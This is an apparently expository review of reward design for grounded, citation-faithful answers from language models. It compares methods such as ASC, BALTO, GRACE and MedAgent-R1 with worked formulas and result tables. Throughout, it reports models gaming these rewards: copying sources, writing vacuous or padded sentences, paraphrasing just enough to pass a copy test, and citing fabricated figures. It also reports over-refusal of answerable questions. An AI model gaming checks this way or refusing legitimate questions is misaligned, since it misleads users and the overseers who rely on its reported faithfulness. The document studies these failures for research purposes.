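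The second figure, citation precision, was higher for systems whose answers seemed less useful. Bing Chat had the highest precision (89.5%) and the lowest usefulness rating (4.34 out of 5), while YouChat had the lowest precision (63.6%) and the highest rating (4.62). Across the four systems, the correlation between precision and usefulness rating was −0.96.

Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains the pattern. Bing Chat's sentences were the closest to the wording of the pages it cited, and systems that stayed closer to their sources generally had more precise citations. But the copied sentences sometimes didn't answer the question. One query, from an Oxford entrance exam, asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. The search results were mostly about biological evolution, and Bing Chat copied statements from them, so its citations were accurate but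 its answer was about the wrong subject.

A correlation across four systems is weak evidence, and the usefulness ratings differed by at most 0.28 points. The annotators also rated usefulness before they checked the citations, so a confident answer full of unsupported claims could still get a high rating. The study does show how a system can earn a high precision score with text that is of little help to the person asking, but it doesn't show that readers are better off with YouChat's answers.

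### When a reader wants a quotation

*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* takes the opposite view and trains models to copy more. It mainly argues that a copied passage serves as its own evidence, because a reader can look for the words in the source without having to decide whether a paraphrase means the same thing. The researchers are particularly concerned with medicine, where patients and even doctors may not know enough about a rare disease to notice a wrong paraphrase.

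They used DPO with training pairs built from only 365 questions and their passages. They tested the resulting models on FaithEval, whose passages contain deliberately false statements that the model is supposed to follow. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters chose the answer given in the passage 92.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the best competing method. The questions were multiple-choice, so a checker's preference for overlapping words can't have inflated the result.

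The researchers filtered the candidate answers not only for copying but also for support, relevance to the question and fluency. Where the correct answer was known, they added it to the end of the best candidate and added wrong answers to competing ones. In a test on another dataset, leaving the copy-heavy answers out of the training data lowered accuracy, but leaving out the added answers lowered it much more, often almost to the level of the untrained model.

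The share of supported sentences does not account for relevance. The researchers distinguish "rational" copying from "blind" copying. Their example of blind copying is CoCoLex, a method that steers a model toward the source's words as it writes. Almost 99% of the words in its answers came from the passages, but on FaithEval only 17.9% of its answers contained the expected answer. The model trained to copy copied 84% of its words from the passages, in much shorter runs, and 37.2% of its answers contained the expected answer.

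Copying helped most when a passage stated the answer clearly. On medical questions where experts had readily agreed about the evidence, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 86.9% for one Llama model and from 76.8% to 84.6% for another. On questions where the experts had at first disagreed, one model gained about two points and the other lost about one. The researchers expected this, because an ambiguous passage may contain no sentence that clearly answers the question.

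The researchers acknowledge that a model trained to rely on its passages will also repeat their errors. The high score on FaithEval measures this tendency to follow a false passage. The tendency is useful when the source is more reliable than the model's memory, for example because the facts have changed since training, and harmful when the source is wrong.

Quotation is therefore useful not only for dosages and contract clauses, where exact wording matters, but also when a reader wants to know what somebody said or when a single sentence in a reliable source can answer a simple question. It works poorly for questions like those on ELI5, where a good answer usually has to combine or explain several passages.

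Pham and colleagues propose a fix that gives credit only for sentences the model writes itself. They accept that some applications need verbatim quotation, and suggest that an ordinary faithfulness reward is enough for those. Their results make this doubtful, because under that reward Qwen learned to quote but left out much of what the questions asked for, and Llama stopped quoting almost entirely. A developer who wants good quotations would have to reward relevance too, and should put the copied words in quotation marks so that readers can tell them from the model's own.

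## Crediting only the sentences a model writes itself

An ordinary support reward credits copied and empty sentences because the source supports them. Pham and colleagues propose a fix, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), which uses the same checker but gives these sentences no credit. It also scores each sentence separately, so a bad sentence no longer gets credit for the good ones around it.

### Three tests for each sentence

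To earn credit, a sentence must first have a copy share below 50%, which makes it authored. The checker must then reject the sentence when it sees only the question, which rules out vacuous sentences. Finally, the checker must accept the sentence when it sees the passages. In symbols, the credit for a sentence y is

$$r(y) = \mathbf{1}[c(y) < \tau]\cdot \mathbf{1}[g(y,q) < \kappa]\cdot \phi(g(y,P))$$

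Here c is the copy share, and g is the checker's probability that the question q, or the passages P, support the sentence. Both thresholds, τ and κ, are 0.5. A bracketed condition counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't, so failing either of the first two tests wipes out the credit. The last factor depends on how sure the checker is:

$$\phi(p) = \max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln \kappa}\right\}$$

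A sentence gets no credit if the checker gives it a probability of 0.5. Credit rises to 0.26 at a probability of 0.6, about 0.6 at 0.76, about 0.85 at 0.9, and 1 at certainty. A simple pass mark would give a sentence at 0.51 as much credit as one at 0.99.

### Comparing sentences with sentences

Unlike GRPO, which compares whole answers, ASC compares individual sentences. It pools the sentences from all the answers sampled for a question, computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their credits, and gives a sentence with credit r an advantage of (r − μ)/σ.

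Suppose the model samples two answers to the bridge question, with two sentences each. The credits are invented:

| Answer | Sentence | Credit | Advantage with ASC | Advantage with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cracks in the piers forced the closure. | 1 | +1.41 | +1 |
| A | Repairs will cost £4 million. | 0 (copied) | −0.94 | +1 |
| B | The crossing should open again in October. | 0.6 | +0.47 | −1 |
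| B | The other seven piers are sound. | 0 (unsupported) | −0.94 | −1 |

The credits have a mean of 0.4. Their squared distances from it are 0.36, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.18, so the standard deviation is 0.424. The first sentence's credit is 0.6 above the mean, so it gets 0.6/0.424 = 1.41. GRPO with the support share as its reward would score answer A at 100% and answer B at 50%. It would make the copied sentence about cost more probable and the useful sentence about October less probable, while ASC does the reverse.

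To test whether this difference matters on real text, Pham and colleagues computed both kinds of advantage for 21,970 authored sentences and compared them with the verdicts of a checker that neither method had used. The correlation was 0.07 for advantages based on whole answers and 0.21 for advantages based on sentences. Both are weak, but the sentence-based advantages give training a more informative signal.

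Because the comparison is relative, ASC can also penalize a sentence that passes all three tests. If four sentences earn 1, 1, 1 and 0.6, the last gets an advantage of −1.73. As the policy improves, the update increasingly favours the sentences the checker accepts with the most confidence, and this checker is more likely to accept sentences that stay close to the passages.

### What the proof covers

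Pham and colleagues prove that a copied, vacuous or unsupported sentence always gets the lowest advantage in its group. That advantage is negative if any sentence in the group earns credit, and zero if none does. They also prove that the order of the advantages depends only on the credits, and that the length of a sentence or its answer affects the sentence's advantage only through the group's mean and standard deviation.

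In this proof, however, "unsupported" means that the checker gives the sentence a probability of at most 0.5. A false sentence that the checker rates at 0.9 earns 0.85, the same as a true one. The proof also doesn't limit how many sentences an answer contains or require them to address the question. A habit can persist after training even if it ranks last. Qwen3.5-9B still copied 22% of its words after training with ASC.

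### Fewer errors, or more sentences?

Pham and colleagues trained the same four Qwen and Llama models with ASC and tested each on five question sets. None of the training questions came from three of these sets, ELI5, ClapNQ and ExpertQA. The team added ExpertQA only after all training had finished, so they can't have tuned anything to it.

The main measure is the authored error rate, the share of authored sentences that the passages don't support. Gemma-4-31B, which wasn't used in training, judged whether each sentence was supported. Against human labels, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported sentences) was 0.81, compared with 0.75 for the checker used in training. A smaller version of *MiniCheck*, also unused in training, counted the supported authored sentences in each answer.

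ASC lowered the error rate (by a median of 38%) and raised the number of supported authored sentences (by a median of 46%) in all 20 combinations of model and question set. The table gives averages over the five question sets. The "sentence reward" is a simpler alternative that compares sentences with each other but gives one point to any supported sentence, copied or not.

| Model and training | Authored error rate (%) | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share (%) | Vacuous (%) | Refusals (%) |
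|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 4.7 | 2.2 | 28.1 | 27.9 | 4.9 |
| Sentence reward | 3.1 | 2.2 | 30.9 | 25.7 | 11.8 |
| ASC | 2.9 | 3.0 | 22.2 | 13.3 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 7.0 | 2.2 | 29.8 | 26.3 | 5.3 |
| Sentence reward | 4.5 | 2.4 | 32.9 | 22.0 | 4.4 |
| ASC | 5.4 | 3.0 | 24.0 | 12.9 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 17.9 | 1.1 | 38.0 | 24.2 | 4.7 |
| Sentence reward | 10.7 | 1.0 | 42.6 | 23.0 | 4.0 |
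| ASC | 10.9 | 1.6 | 24.8 | 13.7 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 24.9 | 0.9 | 40.3 | 20.1 | 4.3 |
| Sentence reward | 14.7 | 0.9 | 49.8 | 17.4 | 2.0 |
| ASC | 16.1 | 1.6 | 24.5 | 14.1 | 2.5 |

On three of the four models, the sentence reward has a slightly lower average error rate than ASC. Pham and colleagues rank only methods that avoid shortcuts, which they define as raising copying, vacuous sentences or refusals by more than 3 points, or shortening answers to less than 85% of their original length. The sentence reward raises copying by a median of 3.8 points, so they usually exclude it, often by a small margin. Among the methods that pass, ASC has the lowest error rate in 18 of the 20 combinations, but in only 8 if the limit is 10 points instead of 3. ASC's clearest advantage is therefore the number of supported sentences the model writes itself, rather than the reliability of each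 one.

The 38% also overstates the reduction in errors per answer, because a model that writes more sentences can lower its error rate without making fewer errors. Unsupported authored sentences per answer fell in 16 of the 20 combinations, but the published counts imply a median fall of only about 11%. For Llama-3.2-3B on ASQA, the error rate dropped from 18.9% to 15.0% while errors per answer rose from 0.10 to 0.13, though that rise is small enough to be chance.

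The 46% increase in supported sentences probably overstates the gain in information. Copying fell on every model while answers grew by only 6% to 12%, so many of the extra authored sentences are probably rewordings of material the model previously copied. On the three question sets that come with reference answers, ASC's answers covered 46.8% of the key points, up from 45.0% before training.

Two human annotators also checked the results without relying on Gemma. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, they labelled one authored sentence from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B and one from the ASC version, without knowing which was which. They found 33.2% of the untrained model's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of ASC's, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). The reduction is about a quarter, smaller than the 38% measured with Gemma for the same model on ELI5.

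### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts of ASC matter, the team trained Qwen3.5-9B with one part changed at a time. The last three columns are averages over the five question sets.

| Version | Error rate, ASQA (%) | Error rate, ExpertQA (%) | Supported authored sentences | Copy share (%) | Vacuous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.1 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 28.1 | 27.9 |
| Full ASC | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 22.2 | 13.3 |
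| No copy test | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 33.3 | 11.2 |
| No vacuity test | 5.2 | 7.5 | 2.9 | 21.3 | 19.1 |
| Whole-answer advantage | 5.4 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 25.1 | 18.3 |
| Pass mark instead of graded credit | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 20.9 | 12.8 |

Without the copy test, the model copied more than it had before training. Its error rate on ASQA was lower than with full ASC, but it wrote fewer supported sentences of its own. Without the vacuity test, vacuous sentences became more common again and the error rate on ExpertQA doubled, rising above the untrained model's.

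The graded credit matters less. Replacing it with a pass mark raised the error rate on all five question sets, but the increase on ASQA was only 0.6 points, smaller than the 1.1-point difference there between two training runs of full ASC.

### How readers rate the answers

ASC beat the untrained models in 51.0% of Gemma's whole-answer comparisons and 49.1% of those by the second judge, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, so its answers were about as good as before training. It beat the policies trained with a KL penalty about 56% of the time and those trained with a copy penalty 65% to 69% of the time. It won only about 51% of the time against the sentence reward.

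Human annotators preferred ASC's answer in 22 pairs and the untrained model's in 12, and called the other 41 ties. This favours ASC, but 34 decided pairs are too few to rule out chance.

One reason the answers aren't clearly better may be that ASC doesn't test for relevance. The KL version of the smaller Qwen wrongly declined the question about lottery winnings in California. The ASC version answered it correctly and added the federal rules on withholding. It then explained that winners can take a jackpot as a lump sum or in 30 annual payments, which the passage supports but the question didn't ask about.

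### Close paraphrase

The copy test only matches words, so a model could learn to change just enough of them to pass. In an answer about Linux, one fewer matching word was enough. The untrained Qwen wrote that Linux "has become increasingly popular over the last several years", in a 21-word sentence that shares 11 words (52%) with the passages in runs of five or more, so it counts as copied. The ASC version made the same point in a sentence of the same length, but wrote "has gained significant popularity over the last several years" and shared 10 words (48%), so its sentence counts as authored.

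However, Pham and colleagues found no general drift toward such sentences. Of ASC's authored sentences, 9.2% had a copy share between 40% and 50%, compared with 11.3% of the untrained models'. They also used ROUGE-L, which counts shared words in the same order, to compare each authored sentence with the most similar sentence in the passages. The median score was 0.42 both before and after training, and near-copies became rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations.

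After 922 training steps, ASC's sentences are about as close to the source as the ones the models already wrote themselves, though longer training might still push the model toward paraphrase. A word-matching test can't show whether the model has combined or explained anything.

### Questions that the passages don't answer

Pham and colleagues report that ASC takes no shortcut in any of the 20 combinations, even with a limit of 1 point. But their rule counts only an increase in refusals as a fault, so a model that answers when it should decline still passes.

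ASC encourages this. The checker accepts the typical refusal when given only the question, so a refusal fails the vacuity test and gets no credit, whether or not it is true. If another sampled answer contains a sentence that gets credit, the update makes the refusal less likely.

Before training, the four models refused 575 times in the comparison, and Gemma judged that the passages didn't answer 85.4% of those questions. ASC answered most of the questions that the models had been right to refuse. In these answers, 5.5% of the authored sentences were unsupported, so the answers consisted mostly of supported statements that didn't answer the question. Gemma preferred ASC's answer to the refusal in only 32.3% of 181 pairs.

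Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with training in grounded refusal, which means declining when the passages don't contain the answer and answering when they do. In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) treat a question as answerable if the retrieved documents entail at least one claim in the reference answer. They then average two F1 scores (harmonic means of precision and recall), one for refusing the unanswerable questions and one for answering the others.

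A model does not do well on this measure by always answering or always refusing. The paper's ASQA test has 610 answerable questions and 338 unanswerable ones. Always answering scores 39%, and always refusing scores 26%.

Song and colleagues' training method, Trust-Align, uses DPO on 19,000 pairs of answers. When the documents are insufficient, the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one tries to answer the question. Llama-3-8B trained this way scored 65% and answered 56% of the questions, slightly below the 64% that were answerable. When they removed the unanswerable questions from the training data, the model answered everything and its score fell to 39%.

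Trust-Align can also make a model refuse too often. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, applied it to Qwen3-4B and tested the model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. The model refused 96.6% of the unanswerable questions, but a judge accepted only 11.5% of its replies to the answerable ones. The same base model trained with ARENA, whose reward doesn't account for missing evidence, got 90.5% of the answerable questions right but refused only 38.7% of the unanswerable ones.

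GRACE gives a reward of 0.5 for a reply in the correct format and another 1 for correctly judging whether the evidence is sufficient. Only a model that rightly decides to answer can earn more, for finding the key evidence and for the answer itself. After this training, the same Qwen model scored 91.6% on answerable questions and refused 66.2% of the unanswerable ones. Training on HotpotQA questions probably helped. The model puts its evidence in a separate block, so it can quote the source without presenting the quotation as its own writing.

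This kind of reward requires knowing which questions are answerable. Zhao and colleagues ensured this by removing the relevant passages from half of their training examples, which requires datasets where people have already marked the evidence. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies models that search for information, instead bases the reward for refusing on how capable the model seems of answering the question. During training, it lowers that reward when the model refuses too often and raises it when the model refuses too rarely. ASC could use either idea to reward correct refusals, but its own three tests don't show which refusals are correct.

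### Other rewards for parts of an answer

Scoring parts of an answer predates ASC, which adds the copy and vacuity tests. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) found that finer rewards gave larger gains than whole-answer rewards on almost every measure.

The closest recent rival, *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), assigns credit to single tokens. It uses a language model to find the unsupported claims in an answer and the exact words that make them wrong, such as an incorrect percentage. Each wrong token gets an advantage of −1. If an answer has N⁻ wrong tokens and N⁺ tokens in supported claims, each supported token gets N⁻/N⁺, so the rewards and penalties cancel out. With 2 wrong tokens and 20 supported ones, for example, each supported token gets +0.1. In an answer without errors, every token gets an advantage of zero, which removes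 the incentive to pad the answer with safe claims.

On RAGTruth, BALTO raised the share of Qwen3-8B's answers without unsupported claims from 40.4% to 98.4%. It scored 71.1% for preserving the information in the untrained model's answers, below the 73.8% for ordinary GRPO trained on the share of correct claims. When Li and colleagues instead gave every supported token a fixed advantage of +1, the preservation score rose to 89.8%, but the share of answers without unsupported claims fell to 72.2%. BALTO's formula also treats a copied supported token like any other supported token, so copying can still earn a positive advantage when the answer has an error elsewhere.

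*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) discourages padding by subtracting a small fixed penalty, ε, for every claim. Each correct claim adds 1, so making a claim raises the expected score only if its probability of being correct is greater than ε. The answer must also pass a relevance threshold, and the additional sentence about lottery jackpots might not have helped it pass.

Judging every sentence separately may also work less well when the parts of an answer depend on each other. *SD-GRPO* (2026), which trained models to write long texts about images, found that in such cases a blend of segment and whole-answer advantages outperformed either one alone. Pham and colleagues tested each one alone for ASC, but not a blend.

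ASC appeared only in October 2026, and nobody seems to have replicated it yet. Some caution seems reasonable, because when Amatya and colleagues reran five similar factuality-training methods, none reproduced in full. One of the five, FactAlign, includes a sentence-level term. Its released model improved on the model it started from, but when they retrained it without the general-purpose part of its training data, it scored 2.6 points below its baseline. ASC's results come from two training runs on Qwen3.5-9B, three on Qwen3.5-4B and one on each Llama model. The KL penalty, the copy penalty and the sentence reward each had one run per model.

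## Adding recall, relevance and correctness to the score

ASC doesn't measure whether an answer includes what the reader needs. The usual way to add this is to combine precision with recall in an F1 score, their harmonic mean.

The F1 score changes the order of the answers about the bridge. The answer that gives the cause and the date, but also makes the unsupported claim that the other piers are sound, has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 2/2, so its F1 score is 0.86. The answer with one fact scores 0.67, and the copied, hedged and vacuous answers score 0. Most readers would probably agree with this order, though someone whose safety depends on the bridge might prefer one supported fact to an unsupported assurance about the piers. The F1 score also doesn't penalize padding. If the writer replaces the unsupported sentence with the two about repair costs, precision rises to 5/5 and recall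 stays at 2/2, so the score is 1, although nobody asked about the cost.

### A complete list of the relevant facts

To measure recall exactly, Santillana chose Formula 1 as the subject. Teams' pit stops, tyre changes and finishing positions are all in public timing data, so a program can list every relevant fact. The benchmark draws 7,253 questions from 157 races.

Each question gives the model data from a race and asks it to explain a decision, in English, Spanish or Portuguese. Some questions concern the undercut, in which a driver stops for fresh tyres before a rival and uses the extra grip to get ahead. For these questions, the relevant facts are the lap on which each driver stopped, the type of move, whether it worked and how much time it gained. A language model extracts the claims from the explanation, and a program compares them with the data.

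The table gives the results for six models that had no training on the task.

| Model | English: precision | Recall | F1 | Portuguese: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3 | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.818 | 0.763 | 0.790 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |
| gpt-5.5 | 0.861 | 0.528 | 0.654 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
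| gemini-2.5-pro | 0.824 | 0.469 | 0.598 | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.820 | 0.420 | 0.555 | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |

Santillana's main example is grok-4.3 in Portuguese, which has the highest precision and the lowest F1 score, but both margins are tiny. It leads gpt-5.5 by 0.001 on precision and trails gemini-2.5-pro by 0.009 on F1. The result for claude-sonnet-4-6 is much more solid. Its Portuguese explanations have the lowest precision of the six and the best F1 score by a wide margin, because they contain 11.7 claims on average, compared with 4.3 for grok-4.3. Ranking the models by precision would put the most informative one last, in Spanish as well as Portuguese.

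In English, grok-4.3 made 8.9 claims per explanation and had the best F1 score of the six models. The two most precise models also had the two best F1 scores, so high precision doesn't always mean that a model is omitting things. The English comparison is a little uneven because a content filter on the hosting platform blocked about a third of the prompts for grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Nobody had trained these models to maximize precision, so their omissions aren't gaming, but a precision score doesn't reflect omissions, whatever their cause.

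Santillana tested whether the models would cover more if asked to, giving five of them a prompt in English that requested every fact the data could support. Mean recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only gemini-2.5-pro and gpt-5.4-mini improved. Most of the fall comes from grok-4.3, whose recall dropped from 0.84 to 0.27. Without it, the mean would have fallen only from 0.55 to 0.52.

It is strange that grok-4.3 stated a third as many of the relevant facts when asked for all of them. Santillana reports that failed claim extractions can silently count as zero, which reversed one ranking until the outputs were re-scored. A similar error could have affected grok-4.3, though there is no direct evidence that it did. The safe conclusion is that asking for completeness didn't raise recall overall.

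Santillana repeated the study with weather forecasts, where each record lists a few facts such as temperature, wind and chance of rain. In English, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest precision of five models (0.86) but the highest recall (0.85, compared with about 0.5 for the other four). In Portuguese, it scored lowest on both. Santillana describes the effect as milder than in Formula 1, because a weather record has less to leave out.

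A complete list doesn't make the score safe to train on either. Santillana fine-tuned several small models on explanations made by filling in a template with the same kind of data. One of them, a Llama model with a billion parameters, reached an F1 score of 0.98, well above all six large models. Santillana acknowledges that it may have just learned the template, and nobody has tested it on questions that the template doesn't fit.

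The grader also checks only the kinds of claim on its list. One model had to explain how a driver held off a rival for two laps. The data recorded that this protected a teammate but didn't name him. The model named the teammate as Verstappen and wrote that the move had affected the title fight. Neither claim was in the data, but the explanation got a perfect precision score because the extractor has no category for such claims.

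### Recall without a complete list

Where no complete list exists, developers use a substitute, such as a stored set of reference claims. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) trains a model to write medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Precision is the share of the note's claims that the conversation entails, and recall is the share of the reference claims that the note entails. The reward is their F1 score multiplied by 10. In some runs, notes with an F1 score below 0.6 received zero reward, which discouraged poor notes and shortened training.

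This method's weakness is that the reference may be wrong or rest on information the model never had. This is a problem in customer support, where the natural references are old replies by human operators. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) therefore counts an operator's claim toward recall only if the knowledge base or the agent's other tools support it. The grader measures precision by comparing the agent's claims with the evidence the agent retrieved, so precision doesn't depend on the operator's reply.

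Rewarding the F1 score led the agent to give substantive answers more often than rewarding precision alone, and its replies matched the intended response better, but it also hallucinated more. The bridge example suggests this trade-off, since a harmonic mean can rise despite an extra error if coverage increases enough.

### True facts about something else

Counting supported facts is another substitute for recall that needs no reference answer. But a fact can be true and have nothing to do with the question. Chen and colleagues at Meta, who trained a model to write long factual answers, point out that a model reciting the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question would score very well on both precision and detail. Their own model's answer about Leon Wildes had a milder form of this problem, moving quickly from the man to immigration law in general.

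Their reward has three parts. If an answer contains T claims and S of them are supported, it earns

$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu J$$

The first two terms reward precision and detail, as before. The new term, J, is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one written by the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. λ sets the weight on detail, and μ sets the weight on the judge's verdict. Some public leaderboards also use judges to screen out unhelpful answers.

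The table shows each part's effect on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o, which was not used in training, preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
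| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and fact count | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and judge | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on facts | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Adding the judge to the precision reward raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by less than two points. Adding the fact count made the results worse at every setting. Chen and colleagues present the reward as a combination of all three parts, but they set λ to 0 for their main model, which leaves out the fact count.

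With μ at 0.1, winning the judge's comparison adds about as much to the score as 10 points of precision. That bonus alone isn't enough to rule out a completely irrelevant answer. An answer on the right subject that makes 44 claims, 30 of them supported, and wins the comparison scores 30/45 + 0.1 = 0.77. An answer about something else that makes 40 claims, all of them supported, loses the comparison and still scores 40/41 = 0.98. The judge probably helped because training compares answers to the same question, which usually differ much less in precision than these two, so a bonus of 0.1 can decide which answer the update favours.

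The 54.4% win rate supports the claim that the answers no longer got worse, but not that their quality improved in general. The rate was 65% on one set of questions and 60% on biographies, but between 47% and 53% on the other four sets. The judge in the reward also made the same comparison as the final evaluation, although it used a much weaker model. No people rated the answers, because checking long answers by hand was too expensive.

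Amatya and colleagues mistakenly left the judge out of their first rerun of this method. They included it in the second, and the results hardly changed. Supported facts per biography fell from 12.1 to 10.9, and precision rose by only about a point. The trained model also lost about 18 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions about common misconceptions. The rerun used a tenth of the original training, so it is weak evidence of what the full method can do.

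The checker here finds its own evidence on the web, so the model has no supplied passages to copy, but it can pad its answer with a practically unlimited number of true, irrelevant facts. A grader that holds five retrieved passages limits the padding to what those passages support. That can still include plenty of irrelevant material, such as the rules on lump-sum payments that ASC's model added to its answer about lottery tax.

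A judge's preference also depends on the criterion it is given. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that its model avoided errors by giving brief, uninformative answers. One fix it tried gave a point whenever a judge found the new answer more informative than the old one, regardless of accuracy. The paper reports a clear trade-off between the number of claims and their accuracy across the fixes, and leaves developers to choose the balance.

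### Requiring a correct answer

If a question has a known answer, the reward can also depend on whether the model answers correctly. This is a strong test of relevance, since facts about immigration law won't answer a question about a drug. But rewarding correctness alone gives the model no reason to base its explanation on the source.

*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical exam questions. The model searches guidelines, drug databases and research abstracts, writes an evidence summary with a citation for each claim, and then answers. The paper's main measure is the fabrication rate, the share of claims that have no citation or cite a passage that doesn't support them.

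When the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, accuracy rose by 5 points and the fabrication rate nearly doubled. In one example, the model correctly recommended metformin and empagliflozin for a man with diabetes who had had a heart attack. It then stated from memory that a trial of empagliflozin had found 38% fewer major cardiovascular events. The real figure was 14%; the 38% reduction was in cardiovascular deaths. The recommendation was right, so the reward was the same as for an accurate explanation.

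Their repair makes credit for a correct answer conditional on the evidence summary. For each claim, an entailment checker gives the probability that a cited search result supports it, using the best result if the claim cites several. If every claim scores above 0.7, the faithfulness reward r is the average of these probabilities. If any claim fails, r is −0.5. Leaving out two smaller terms, for useful searches and for fewer of them, the reward is

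$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{answer correct}]\cdot\mathbf{1}[r > 0] + 0.5\,r$$

The second bracket is the gate. Suppose the answer is correct, but one claim in the summary fails. With the gate, the reward is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, which is lower than the 0.45 given to a faithful but wrong answer whose claims all score 0.9. Without the gate, the unfaithful correct answer would get the higher reward, 0.75.

The table gives the results. Completeness is an F1 score that compares the model's claims with the claims three physicians thought a good evidence summary should contain.

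| Training | Accuracy (%) | Fabrication rate (%) | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.6 | 16.5 | 65.1 |
| Correctness reward only | 74.6 | 31.8 | 58.7 |
| Full reward | 75.1 | 4.7 | 82.6 |
| Full reward without the gate | 75.0 | 12.8 | 74.2 |

The full reward cut the fabrication rate to 4.7% without reducing accuracy. Results were nearly the same for a 14-billion-parameter model, which had a fabrication rate of 30.5% with the correctness reward and 4.3% with the full one. The full reward also increased dependence on sources. When the researchers replaced search results with results for unrelated questions, accuracy fell by 17 points for the model trained with the full reward, compared with 5 points for the model trained only on correctness.

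This reward could have encouraged very short summaries, because each extra claim is another chance to fail the gate. The completeness score suggests it didn't, since an F1 score of 82.6 requires a recall of at least 70% even with perfect precision. To check for vaguer wording, the researchers counted medical terms per sentence and found slightly more than in the model trained only on correctness (2.3 against 2.1). This count would miss a hedge such as "may reduce", which leaves the medical terms in place. When they doubled the weight on faithfulness, they saw hedging, and accuracy fell by about a point.

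On 200 labelled pairs, the entailment checker caught 84.2% of unsupported claims, and 12.5% of the claims it flagged were supported. The researchers chose the 0.7 threshold on those same pairs, so the checker may do worse on other data. It reads at most 512 tokens of evidence. A search can return five passages, and a single guideline passage can fill that limit, so if the checker receives them as one text, it may read little beyond the first. It also compares a claim with one search result at a time, so a claim that combines two results can fail even if the two together support it. Under the gate, the model then loses all credit for a correct answer because of that one failure.

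The 4.7% comes from GPT-5.5, which judged the final summaries, and not from this checker. Two physicians who reviewed 300 of the claims agreed with GPT-5.5's judgments 91% of the time. The policy therefore doesn't seem to have gained much by exploiting the checker's mistakes. Chen, Zhang and Cai acknowledge that both kinds of check may overlook misleading emphasis or a missing caveat.

The experiment shows that faithfulness training can repair a correctness reward. Whether a correctness reward can repair faithfulness training matters more for the shortcuts here, but the experiment provides much less evidence on that because the researchers did not train a model on faithfulness alone. The summaries may have stayed informative because of the correctness reward or for some other reason. The method also needs an answer key, which a news summary or an open question doesn't have.

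Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) found some evidence in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* that adding correctness to the score doesn't remove empty text. They trained small models that reason step by step before answering questions about a supplied text. If the final answer was correct, each reasoning sentence scored 1 if the text supported it and −1 if it didn't. If the answer was wrong, every sentence scored −1. The models learned to add supported sentences that contributed nothing to the reasoning, which still scored 1 each when the final answer was correct.

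Their fix compares each supported sentence with the earlier ones. A sentence that means nearly the same as an earlier one loses 0.2, and the deduction grows with each further repetition until the sentence earns nothing. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy from 61.1% to 62.3% and the share of faithful answers from 77.9% to 79.8%. The gains are small, and the penalty catches only repetition, so a new fact that doesn't help with the question would still earn full credit.

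### Rewarding recall without precision

The opposite mistake is to reward what an answer includes and ignore everything else it says. Developers often do this when they train models on rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer to a particular question should contain. The standard reward is the weighted share of items the answer satisfies, which is a form of recall. In RubricHub, a widely used collection, about 90% of the items ask for something to be present and about 9% for something to be absent.

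In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on RubricHub's medical questions. In the table, precision is the share of sentences that are correct and necessary for the checklist, so it is stricter than a support share. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5.4, judging without the checklist, preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

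| Reward | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Length (characters) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – |
| Standard checklist | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1 |
| Checklist with two general items added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 65.4 |
| FORK (recall and precision) | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0 |

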